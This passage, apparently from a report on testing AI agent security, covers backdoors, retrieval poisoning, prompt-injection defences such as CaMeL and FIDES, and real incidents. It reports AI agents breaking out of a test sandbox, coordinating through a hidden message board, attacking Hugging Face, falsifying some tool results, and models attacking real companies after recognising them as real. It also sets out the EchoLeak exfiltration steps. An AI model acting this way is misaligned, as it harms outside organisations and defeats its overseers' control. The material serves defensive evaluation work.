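A simpler method did recover the trigger whenever the backdoor worked well. It added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, so the experiment shows that a defender can recognise a trigger, which is easier than finding one. Two-token triggers made from the same list would give 576 million candidates. Most of the models were also trained on data in which 10% of the examples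 were poisoned, far more than the tiny fraction that Souly and colleagues needed. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, although a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak deserves suspicion.

A detector can be useful without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies its method to a model with a backdoor triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator would have known from them where to look.

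### Documents that arrive during use

An attacker who can get a document into the assistant's prompt doesn't need a backdoor. Retrieval-augmented generation means searching a collection of documents and putting the results in the prompt, as the office assistant does. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes attacks that enter through the document collection, uploaded files, graphs of linked facts and the system's stored memory. Planted content can persist from one conversation to the next.

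The assistant's developers can list its untrusted sources today, but the list will become incomplete when someone connects a new tool or lets a supplier edit a shared folder. Existing sources change too, as Kraishan found with tool servers that silently altered what they advertised. Copying text can also hide its origin. If a salesperson copies a paragraph from a customer's website into a proposal, the document store will hold it in an internal file under an employee's name.

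Even with a complete list, a test on one document store says little about another. The search usually compares the question with every document and returns the *k* closest matches. A planted document has to be among them and then has to influence the answer:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(influences the answer, if retrieved)

Both probabilities depend on the other documents in the store. Suppose an attacker plants a file with false bank details for a supplier, and the assistant retrieves five files per question. If the test store has three genuine files about that supplier, the search will probably return the planted one too. If the real store has 40 closer matches, the search won't return it, and the test has overstated the danger. The test could also understate the danger if the test store contains a genuine invoice that contradicts the false details and the real store doesn't.

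*ToxicRAG* (2026) tested attacks on stores of 1,000 to 100,000 documents, with 5 to 100 documents retrieved per question. These numbers affected some attacks more than others, so an evaluator can't apply one simple correction to predict how a result from one store would change in another. *KEPo* (2026) found that attacks on systems that organise documents as a graph worked better when more poisoned texts supported each other, but linking unrelated texts could make the attacks less effective.

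Published tests often use document stores that are very different from a company's. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) follows an earlier study in using two Wikipedia collections, with 5,233,329 and 2,681,468 passages, and keeps them fixed throughout each experiment. A company's store contains contracts, duplicates and abandoned drafts, and it changes daily. The company would learn more by planting documents in a private copy of its own store and repeating the test after large changes.

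### The effect on each method

If the developers don't know that a customer's text can reach the document store, taint analysis will treat that text as trusted and report nothing. Poisoned training data, such as an old web page, are even harder to trace, because they influence the assistant's tool calls through the model's weights, which leaves no path to follow in the source code. Treating all of the model's output as untrusted avoids both problems.

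In behavioural testing, even 30,000 failed attacks give no information about a backdoor that a particular phrase triggers, unless some of them contained that phrase. Comparing two models may not help either, because the same poisoned web pages may be in both models' training data.

Some specifications also come from examples. The statistical oracle for the office assistant used past records, in which the assistant sent outside messages in response to 2% of emails. If an attacker was already stealing documents when the developers measured that rate, the oracle will treat the thefts as normal.

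A correct proof can still give false assurance, because local robustness guarantees only that the classification stays the same under small changes to the input, not that it is right. Suppose an attacker added fraudulent emails labelled "harmless" to the email filter's training data. The trained filter might then pass a fraudulent email, and a verifier could prove that it also passes every email within distance ε of that one.

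*Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2025) expresses the wider problem in logical notation. Verifying ordinary software means checking whether *E*, *M* ⊨ *P*, or whether program *M* has property *P* in environment *E*. For machine learning, Wing replaces this with *D*, *M* ⊨ *P*, where *M* is the model and *D* is a mathematical description of the data it will receive. Most of these data don't exist yet, so *D* relies on assumptions about how they will resemble the data already available, and an attacker has an incentive to violate those assumptions.

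### Provenance records, signatures and bills of materials

Provenance is the record of where data, code or a model came from and who changed it. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (ETSI, 2021) called it key to the integrity of important AI systems, but found no laws, policies or standards specifically about securing the supply of data. Google recommends recording the provenance of training datasets, pretrained models, software libraries and the human ratings that developers use to improve a model. The record should also include every cleaning or labelling step, because someone could tamper with the data at each one.

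Model signing protects the finished files. The publisher calculates a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. The company recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a weight or inserted hidden code in a file since the publisher signed it.

A bill of materials lists a product's parts. For ordinary software, it lists the libraries and their versions. For a model, it can also list the base model, the training datasets and any fine-tuning. Two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can record this information.

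These records are most useful after someone discovers a problem. If researchers find poisoned documents in a public dataset, a company with a good bill of materials can check within minutes whether its model was trained on that dataset. Without one, the company may never find out. However, the bill lists only what the publisher discloses, and many publishers disclose little about their training data.

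Even complete and accurate records can't show that a model is harmless. A publisher who plants a backdoor can still give the model a valid signature. A record of the training data in Souly and colleagues' experiment could list all 250 poisoned documents without showing that they were poisoned. For subliminal learning, the record might accurately describe the data as numbers from another model.

In Goldwasser and colleagues' stronger construction, the data and the algorithm are exactly what the client ordered, and only the random numbers are wrong. The researchers suggest that the client could supply the random numbers and require a mathematical proof that the firm used them correctly. The proof would take considerably more computation to produce than the training itself, and it would not reveal poisoned data.

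Provenance is harder to establish for data that arrive while a system is in use, although some agent designs track each piece of data's origin as the agent runs. A mail server can check that a message came from a supplier's domain, but a message from a thief who has taken over the supplier's account will pass the check. A check of the salesperson's proposal would also miss the customer's paragraph, because the file's record names only the employee who saved it.

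## What do real failures show about testing only the code or only the model?

In each of the three recent incidents below, a model did something harmful and a weakness in the surrounding software let it affect real systems or data. These cases include only failures, since a problem caught early by testing the code or the model would not have become an incident. They therefore show that the two kinds of failure can combine, but not how often this happens or how often one kind of testing is enough.

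The investigators established what happened in some detail. They mostly did not check by experiment which earlier tests would have prevented it, so any conclusion about missed tests is an inference.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot resembles the hypothetical office assistant, in that it answers an employee's questions using the employee's mail and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending a single email. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public material:

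1. The attacker sends an email with instructions for Copilot, worded like a normal business request to the recipient. Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier doesn't flag it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something confidential. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and the model follows the instructions. Its answer includes an image whose web address contains the confidential data.
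3. A filter that should remove outside links misses this one, because it is written in a less common form.
4. The employee's program tries to load the image automatically. It accepts images only from approved sites, but one of these is a Microsoft service that fetches other addresses on request, and it passes the data to the attacker's server.

The employee doesn't have to click on anything, and sees at most a broken image.

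Behavioural testing could have found the model's part in this if the testers had adapted their emails until the classifier let one through. They would also have needed an oracle that checked the model's text, because Copilot couldn't send email and the model only wrote text, without ever requesting a forbidden action. A tester who searched a log of tool requests for stolen files, as in the salary-file test, would have concluded that the attack had failed.

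Testers could have found the flaws in the software without using a model. They could have written answers by hand, using every form of link that the program displays, and checked whether the filter removed each link. Taint analysis that treated the model's output as untrusted might have traced that output to the image request. Testers could also have checked whether any of the approved sites would fetch an address supplied by a stranger. However, testers who looked only at the code might have considered these flaws minor, because a link in Copilot's own answer seems harmless unless the tester knows that an outsider's email can dictate it.

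The combination was foreseeable. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, writes that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. The danger arises whenever a system has access to private data, reads text from untrusted sources and can send data out.

Reddy and Gujral's analysis gives some support to the view that work on the software alone would have been enough. They list eight defences and expect four to stop the automatic leak: a list of permitted addresses, a strict browser policy, a controlled relay for images and human approval. None of these changes the model. But they ran no experiments, and Microsoft already had a browser policy with a list of approved sites. That policy would have worked only if someone had noticed that one of those sites could pass data on.

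In their list, they also seem too pessimistic about another defence, which is to keep outside mail away from questions about internal matters. They mark it as failing to stop the leak, but elsewhere they say it would make the attack "fail by design". The second claim is more convincing, because the model can't follow instructions it never receives. The drawback is that Copilot would ignore some useful mail.

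Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips the less common links and embedded images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to limit Copilot's use of outside mail. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports no evidence that criminals had used the flaw. It also quotes Microsoft's advisory, which calls the flaw "AI command injection", a term that describes the model's part but leaves out the link filter and the approved site.

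### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, the model-hosting company Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Five days later, OpenAI said that the intruders were its own agents, which were supposed to be taking a security test in a sealed environment. OpenAI later published a technical report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also investigated the agents' behaviour with help from a researcher at Redwood Research, and published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

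The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks. In each one, an agent had to use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible.

Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, a service OpenAI provided for installing software packages. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the tasks discussed in the messages, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

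The agents worked out within hours how to calculate the flags. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about that scorer. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the calculated flags. The test oracle was therefore faulty too, and someone who looked only at the scores could have mistaken cheating for skill.

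Weaknesses at both companies let the agents do real damage. At OpenAI, many tests shared credentials for the package service. One flaw in the service let agents exchange a forged token for a valid one with administrator rights, and other flaws let them reach the internet. At Hugging Face, a malicious dataset exploited two ways of running code in the company's data-processing system, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents ran code on 41 production workers (programs that process datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories.

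Hugging Face could only have tested the code, since the model wasn't its own. The flaws in its code resembled CVE-2025-32434, the PyTorch flaw that let a model file run code when someone opened it. Taint analysis could plausibly have traced data from an uploaded file to a function that runs commands. Fixing these flaws would have closed that route to human attackers too, although the agents had also found users' credentials exposed on the public internet.

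At OpenAI, a network test that only tried direct connections to the internet could have been misleading. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect directly, so the agent went through the package service instead. A proof that the network rules block direct connections would not have covered that route either. To find it, testers would have had to attack every service the agents could reach.

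OpenAI also had several warnings:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | None reported |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning led staff to the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The package service failed, and staff found an unauthorised user and signs of administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
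| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but agents succeeded by another route early on 8 July.

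Behavioural testing could have found the models' part in the failure, and some of the evidence was already in OpenAI's training records. When OpenAI reviewed them, it found that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure had increased during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that the model had sometimes earned rewards for it. Testing agents one at a time would probably have understated the danger, because agents on the message board built on each other's discoveries, and some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others.

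OpenAI has since created a test of how often models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the system prompt and software that customers use. Even that might not have been enough, because a hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers would still have left seven, and a single agent discovered how to make Hugging Face's server reveal its files.

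OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but METR's investigators did not assess the safeguards, and staff had already responded to one alert in June by letting the test continue.

The transcripts have limits as evidence. Agents had falsified the results of some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, though only in small experiments. But OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

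After the attack, OpenAI removed the package service from its research test environment, isolated the agents' code more strongly and restricted network access. It shut down the research model and reported the flaws to JFrog, which develops Artifactory. It is also extending its monitoring, changing how it trains models and setting clearer rules for when staff must stop a test. METR did not evaluate these changes.

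### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, a model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation, with three organisations affected in total. The tests used an environment run by a partner company, Irregular. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

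The three models involved behaved differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of a fictional target. In four runs it obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. It recognised in all four that the system was real, but did not stop for that reason.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's systems. Early on, its written reasoning stated that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation.
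- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

This is the clearest case where one kind of testing would have been enough to prevent the harm. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models didn't need to find a flaw to get online, because the path was open. Someone could have tried to reach an outside website from each machine before the test began. None of the six runs could have harmed anyone if the connection had been closed. Anthropic says that checking all the internet paths beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

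But a connection test would not have shown how the models behave when a target turns out to be real. Anthropic cautions that its three incidents were not a controlled comparison. Evaluators could study this behaviour safely in a sealed environment by planting signs that a target is real, such as a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, and counting how often each model stops. Better model behaviour would not have been enough either, since even the research model stopped only after it had broken in.

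The models also relied on basic flaws in the organisations' own security, such as weak passwords and pages that required no login. Ordinary security testing often finds such flaws. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic had evidence of the models' behaviour months before anyone examined it. The earliest incidents were in April, and the review found all three within two days of starting on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. It plans to monitor test transcripts more continuously and check its partners' environments more rigorously, and it was discussing an independent review with METR. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) adds that Anthropic temporarily halted some training and made organisational changes, though this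 comes from an AI-generated summary.

Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their aims match what people want). That description fits the open connection and the false statement in the prompt, but it fits the four Opus 4.7 runs less well, because the model continued after recognising that the company was real.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is a poor estimate of the risk. Anthropic does not say how many runs had both an open connection and a target the model was struggling to reach, and the rate among those runs could be much higher. The figure also covers only one company's tests. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that disclosures from two laboratories in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry.

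## How are code analysis and behavioural testing combined in one evaluation?

In a combined evaluation, the results of each method help decide where to apply the next. For safety-critical systems that contain AI, Bensalem and colleagues recommend analysing and testing the whole system first, then examining the AI component on its own. Examining the component alone can miss risks that arise from its interaction with the rest of the system. An evaluator could follow the same order with the office assistant.

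### The procedure on the office assistant

The evaluator starts with a threat model, which lists who might attack, what each attacker can reach and what they might want. Here, the attackers might be a stranger who can send email, a supplier who can edit a shared folder, and the unknown publisher of the downloaded model. She then lists the assistant's parts, the sources of the text it reads, and every action that could do harm. Each combination of attacker and action gives her a question to answer, such as whether a stranger's email can make the assistant send the salary file.

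Next, she searches the code for dangerous operations and traces backwards from them, treating the model's output as untrusted. Suppose this static analysis shows that `run_script` passes the model's output to the command line and that an old mail-forwarding function skips the permission check.

To test these suspicions, she makes an isolated copy of the assistant and replaces the model with a short program that outputs whatever requests she writes. One request contains the name of a sales report followed by a command that creates an empty file. The file appears, so the weakness in `run_script` is real. Her request to forward a message fails because the developers no longer offer that function as a tool. They should still delete the function in case someone reconnects it.

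The permission check is small enough to prove. Bensalem and colleagues leave formal verification of a machine-learning component until testing has stopped finding errors. The same order makes sense for ordinary code, since one failed test can save the effort of attempting a proof. Suppose the company has replaced the user's click of approval with an allow-list, a fixed list of addresses to which the assistant may write:

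```python
def allowed(request):
    if request.kind != "send":
        return True
    return all(r in ALLOWED for r in request.recipients)
```

A solver can prove that this function never allows a "send" request with a recipient who isn't on the list. The proof doesn't cover code that bypasses the function, so the evaluator returns to static analysis to confirm that every message passes through the function, that no tool can change the list, and that no other kind of request can send data out.

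Finally, she sends the complete assistant many hostile emails and records the model's requests. Because static analysis found the path to `run_script`, she writes some of the emails to make the model put a command after a report's name. AgentFuzz automates this kind of search. If one of the emails succeeds, the developers know that a stranger can exploit the weakness and that they need to fix it urgently.

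She also returns to the code when the model fails a behavioural test. Suppose an email causes the model to issue a request to send the salary file to an outside address. She copies that request from the log and submits it directly to the permission check. If the check blocks it, the code has contained the model's mistake. If the check allows it, the developers have a fault to repair and can test the repair with the same request. Another email might reveal a route for leaking data that she had missed, such as a report script that publishes its output on a web page customers can read. She would then search the code for every other script that publishes its output.

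### Four unauthorised requests in 1,000 attacks

Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 different hostile emails, and the model responds to four of them with an unauthorised request to send a document. At that rate of 0.4%, 10,000 similar attacks would produce about 40 such requests. Because the estimate is based on only four cases, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 11 to 102 requests.

The allow-list blocks the three requests that name an outside address, but not the fourth, which would send the salary file to the whole sales team. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the check will block requests that name an outside address from any model, however many emails the attacker sends and even if future attacks don't resemble the ones in the test.

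But the sales team is on the list, so the fourth message goes out. At that rate, 10,000 similar attacks would produce about 10 harmful messages to permitted recipients, though this estimate rests on a single case and the true figure could be anywhere from less than 1 to about 56. Such messages can do serious damage, for example by giving the accounts department a criminal's bank details or sending a contract to a permitted supplier whose mailbox a thief controls.

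### Refusal by the model and refusal by code

In the other 996 attacks, the model made no unauthorised request, so the permission check had nothing to block. SC Media, a trade publication, warns that such tests can show that a model behaves safely without showing that the system is secure. Like OWASP, it recommends testing the controls directly, as though the model had obeyed the attacker.

To do this, the evaluator can write out the request that each of the 1,000 emails was meant to produce and submit them all to the check. Suppose 700 name an outside recipient and 300 name only permitted ones:

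| | Check blocks the request | Check allows the request |
|---|---|---|
| Model made the request | 3 | 1 |
| Model did not make the request | 697 | 299 |

An ordinary behavioural test would count the 299 attacks in the bottom right as failed, but only the model prevented the harm. If the company switched to a model that obeyed every email, the number of harmful messages would rise from 1 to 300, while the number sent to outsiders would stay at zero.

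SC Media also criticises reports that list vulnerabilities without showing which controls the testers examined. A joint verdict on the office assistant could instead be organised by what must not happen:

| Harm | Protection | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A message goes to an address off the list | Proven check | Blocked for every request, if the assumptions hold |
| A harmful message goes to a permitted address | The model alone | About 10 in 10,000 similar attacks |
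| Text from an email runs as a command | Repaired `run_script` | Weakness confirmed, repaired and retested |
| A hidden line slants a summary | The model alone | No reliable measurement |

Given this verdict, the evaluator might approve the assistant for everyday mail but advise the company to remove the salary file from its document store.

### CaMeL and FIDES

The company could keep the file in the store if the software enforced a better rule, such as "the contents of a document may go only to people who are allowed to read it". To apply this rule, the software has to determine whether the text of a message came from the salary file. An ordinary agent loses this information because the model receives everything as one run of text.

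CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps track by dividing the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted data. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the untrusted data and extracts values such as a name or a date. It has no tools.
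3. An interpreter runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, an ordinary Python function checks these records and allows or denies the call.

For example, if the user asks the office assistant to send the March figures to the address in Anna's last email, the plan might be:

```python
mail = last_email(sender="Anna")
address = extract("Anna's new address", mail)
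figures = find_document("March figures")
send_message(address, figures)
```

A hidden instruction in the email could make the quarantined model return a thief's address, but it couldn't add a step to the plan or replace the March figures with the salary file. The interpreter records that the address came from an email, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient would stop the message. The policy would also stop a message to a genuine address taken from the email, so the user would have to supply the address some other way.

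*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo and performs comparably on ordinary tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest.

The loss may be larger with a weaker model. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, without attacks, it completed 49. They didn't run an unprotected agent for comparison, so these results don't show how many of the 48 failures CaMeL caused. In 22 tasks, the model's plan didn't do what the user wanted.

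*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses a similar idea. FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions on each source. If Ben, Carl and Dina may read one document and Carl, Dina and Eva may read another, only Carl and Dina may receive a summary of both. Code checks the labels before each tool call. One policy allows actions with consequences only if they come from trusted data, and another allows data to go only to people who may read it.

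Under the first policy, a single untrusted email in the conversation could block every important action that follows. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planning model only their names. The planning model can query a quarantined model about a variable and restrict the form of the answer, for example by allowing only yes or no when checking whether an email requests a meeting. A hostile email could still cause a wrong answer, but it couldn't pass instructions to the planning model through a yes-or-no answer.

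Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent without policies, 152 injections succeeded, while none succeeded against FIDES with policies. None succeeded against an ordinary agent with the same policies either, but that agent became much less useful. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
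|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Some of this loss was due to GPT-4o, which often confused the variables. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with the reasoning model o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Newer models would probably do better, but they wouldn't help with tasks that the policies block on purpose. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is the same behaviour a prompt injection relies on.

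The figure of zero successful injections also depends on how successes were counted. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three against FIDES with policies, and the researchers reclassified them after reading the records. Across all the agents, they excluded attacks that the policies had in fact blocked, actions that the policies allowed, and attacks that changed only the wording of a text. A company might well count an attack of this last kind, such as one that slants a summary, as a success.

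The researchers also marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels matched the attacks perfectly. A real company's labels would be less accurate, because copying text can hide where it came from.

Costa and colleagues prove that their label-tracking method can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose *d*₁ and *d*₂ are two versions of the company's data that differ only in their secrets, and *g* is the effect of a particular sequence of tool calls. Explicit secrecy means that an outsider sees no difference between *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂).

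However, the secret data may influence which tools the agent calls, and the proof doesn't cover this. If the assistant replies to a supplier only when the budget is above €1 million, the supplier can learn something about the budget from a reply that doesn't mention it. A stronger guarantee would rule this out, but the researchers consider it too restrictive to be practical.

CaMeLoT, the 2026 extension of CaMeL that gives Nikolaou and colleagues' paper its name, checks the plan before any of it runs. It converts the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that examines every path through those states. One of its rules is

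**AG**(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

**AG** means "in every state on every path", so the rule requires every direct message to have a trusted recipient. If a plan breaks a rule, the model checker produces an example of the violation, which the privileged model uses to revise the plan.

CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of actions, such as requiring approval before a message goes out. It fully covered 22 of 28 CaMeL security policies before the plan ran. The other six depended at least partly on facts available only while the plan runs, such as who has access to a shared file. In a separate test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had chosen rules they expected CaMeL to miss. Their AgentDojo runs contained no prompt injections, so they provide no new evidence about resistance to attack.

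With any of these designs, the evaluator can concentrate her proofs on the interpreter and the policies. She still needs behavioural testing to check the values that the quarantined model extracts. For example, she could count how often a hostile invoice makes the model report the wrong amount.

### Huang, Halak and Kang's scoring rules

A company with many AI systems may want a figure for comparing them. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) proposes a way to calculate one from written evidence. An assessor looks in specified files for signs of each security control and scores it from 0 to 3. For example, a service with no limit on how often users can send requests scores 0 for rate limiting, one with a fixed limit scores 1, and one whose limit adapts to circumstances scores 3. The full list has 62 controls, but the researchers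 used only 15 because the rest usually leave no evidence in public code.

The scores then go into rules based on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems and measures against them. The researchers decided which controls each measure requires and which it accepts as alternatives:

strength of measure = min(weakest required control, strongest alternative)

KServe, a program for serving models, scored 2 for access control, 1 for rate limiting, 0 for abuse detection and 2 for performance monitoring. If a measure required access control, rate limiting and either abuse detection or performance monitoring, its strength would be min(1, 2) = 1.

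Each attack technique then gets a feasibility level from 0 to 3, where 3 is the easiest for the attacker. If any core measure against a technique has strength 0, the level is 3. The level is 0 only if every core measure has strength 3 and every optional one has at least 2. The overall index multiplies each technique's feasibility by its impact and adds up the results. The researchers set every impact to 2. KServe had 19 techniques at level 3, 9 at level 2, 24 at level 1 and 2 at level 0, so its index was

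2 × (19 × 3 + 9 × 2 + 24 × 1 + 2 × 0) = 198

The researchers then recalculated the index for five projects as if up to eight controls had the top score.

| Project | Index before | Index after | Techniques at level 3, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19, 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25, 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42, 38 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30, 25 |
| Cassava example | 324 | 266 | 54, 43 |

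KServe's fall from 198 to 184 was therefore hypothetical, and its 19 most feasible techniques stayed at the same level. Huang and colleagues also changed copies of KServe and vLLM, adding an automatic bill of materials and a CodeQL scan. Only one technique in each project moved down a level. By the same calculation, KServe's index would fall from 198 to 196.

A solver also proved four properties of the scoring rules, in 302 separate checks. The results always stay between 0 and 3, every set of scores produces a result, the program picks the level that the rules specify, and a higher score for a control never makes an attack look more feasible. The last property is useful when an assessor is unsure of a score, because rounding it down can't make the system look safer.

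None of this proves that KServe is secure. A correct calculation still gives a wrong result if the scores entered are wrong, and the assessors often disagreed about the scores. Two people scored 15 controls for two projects and gave the same score in only 60% of cases. Nearly all the other scores differed by one level, but for KServe's vulnerability scanning, one person gave 0 and the other gave 2.

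The results also depend on the rules the researchers chose. When they treated every control as required, all five projects got the maximum index of 324 both before and after the improvements.

The assessors also don't attack the system they score, so a fault like the one GRIEF found in a serving engine's cache could leave the index unchanged. The index can help a company check that certain safeguards exist and notice when one disappears, but it can't replace the tests on the office assistant. Huang and colleagues describe it as a rough summary, not an estimate of real-world risk.

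### Assurance cases

The evaluator still has to explain how a proof, a success rate and several assumptions support one conclusion. Engineers of aircraft and other dangerous systems do this with an assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe it as a structured argument in which evidence supports small claims, which in turn support a larger one. For the office assistant, the main claim might be that at most 60 in 10,000 hostile emails cause it to send a harmful message. The supporting claims would be:

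- **No message goes to an address off the list.** The evidence is the proof of the permission check, the search for other routes and the requests submitted directly to the check. This assumes that the mail server doesn't add recipients.
- **At most 60 in 10,000 hostile emails cause a harmful message to a permitted recipient.** The evidence is the one case in 1,000 attacks, with its upper limit of about 56 in 10,000. This assumes that real attacks resemble the tests.
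- **The company uses the system that the evaluator tested.** The evidence is a record of the versions of the model, code and settings. This assumes that nobody changes them without telling her.

Written this way, the argument is obviously weak at its second claim, because attackers adapt and that makes the claim's assumption doubtful. The main claim can't be any stronger than that assumption.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain why the evidence should include more than tests. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. But if engineers have examined its design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same test makes another 10*n* hours without failure likely. The evaluator could reach that level of confidence in the permission check but not in the language model,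 because nobody understands the model's internal workings well enough.

They therefore recommend surrounding AI components with simpler "guards" that engineers can fully check, citing nuclear power stations as a model. A station's operating and limitation systems keep the plant within safe limits most of the time, and a separate shutdown system provides the guarantee. In the office assistant, the permission check rarely has to act because the model itself resists most attacks, but the guarantee about outsiders comes from the check.

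### Why failure rates can't simply be multiplied

If the company adds two filters for hostile email and each misses 1% of attacks, it is tempting to conclude that both will miss only 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000. This is correct only if the filters fail independently. The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, if the first missed)

Suppose each filter misses 10 of 1,000 test attacks, and both miss 8 of the same emails, perhaps because those emails are in a language that neither filter handles well. Then 8 in 1,000 attacks get past both filters, which is 80 times the rate you would get by multiplying the two filters' miss rates.

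According to Bloomfield and Rushby, confirming that two components fail independently is infeasible when the required failure rate is very low, because it would take too many tests. There is also little reason to expect independence, since some inputs are difficult for every system. An attacker makes the problem worse because he can keep looking for an email that gets past both filters. The evaluator should therefore measure the filters together and use the combined result. Human approval has the same weakness. If an email falsely claiming that a supplier's bank details have changed fools the model, it may also fool the employee who approves the payment.

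The allow-list avoids this problem for outside addresses because it checks whether the address is on the list, regardless of how the email is worded.

Code analysis and behavioural testing can also share blind spots. If the evaluator didn't know that suppliers could edit the shared folder, she would treat it as trusted in her static analysis and never put an attack in it during her behavioural tests. Both methods would indicate that the folder was safe, but only because they relied on the same mistaken assumption.

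### Changes that require a new evaluation

SC Media gives the example of a system that passed its tests six months ago and has since gained three document collections and two connections to outside services. The old results don't show whether its access rules still hold. Repeating the whole evaluation after every change would be expensive, but the supporting claims in the assurance case show which evidence a change affects. For the office assistant, the evaluator might use the following guide:

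| Change | What to repeat | What usually remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| New model | File scan, loading test and behavioural attacks | Proof of the permission check |
| New system prompt | Behavioural attacks | Analysis of the code |
| New tool | Threat model, code analysis and attacks that use the tool | Proof, if the tool can't send data without passing through the check |
| New source of documents | Threat model, data-flow analysis and attacks through that source | Proof of the permission check |
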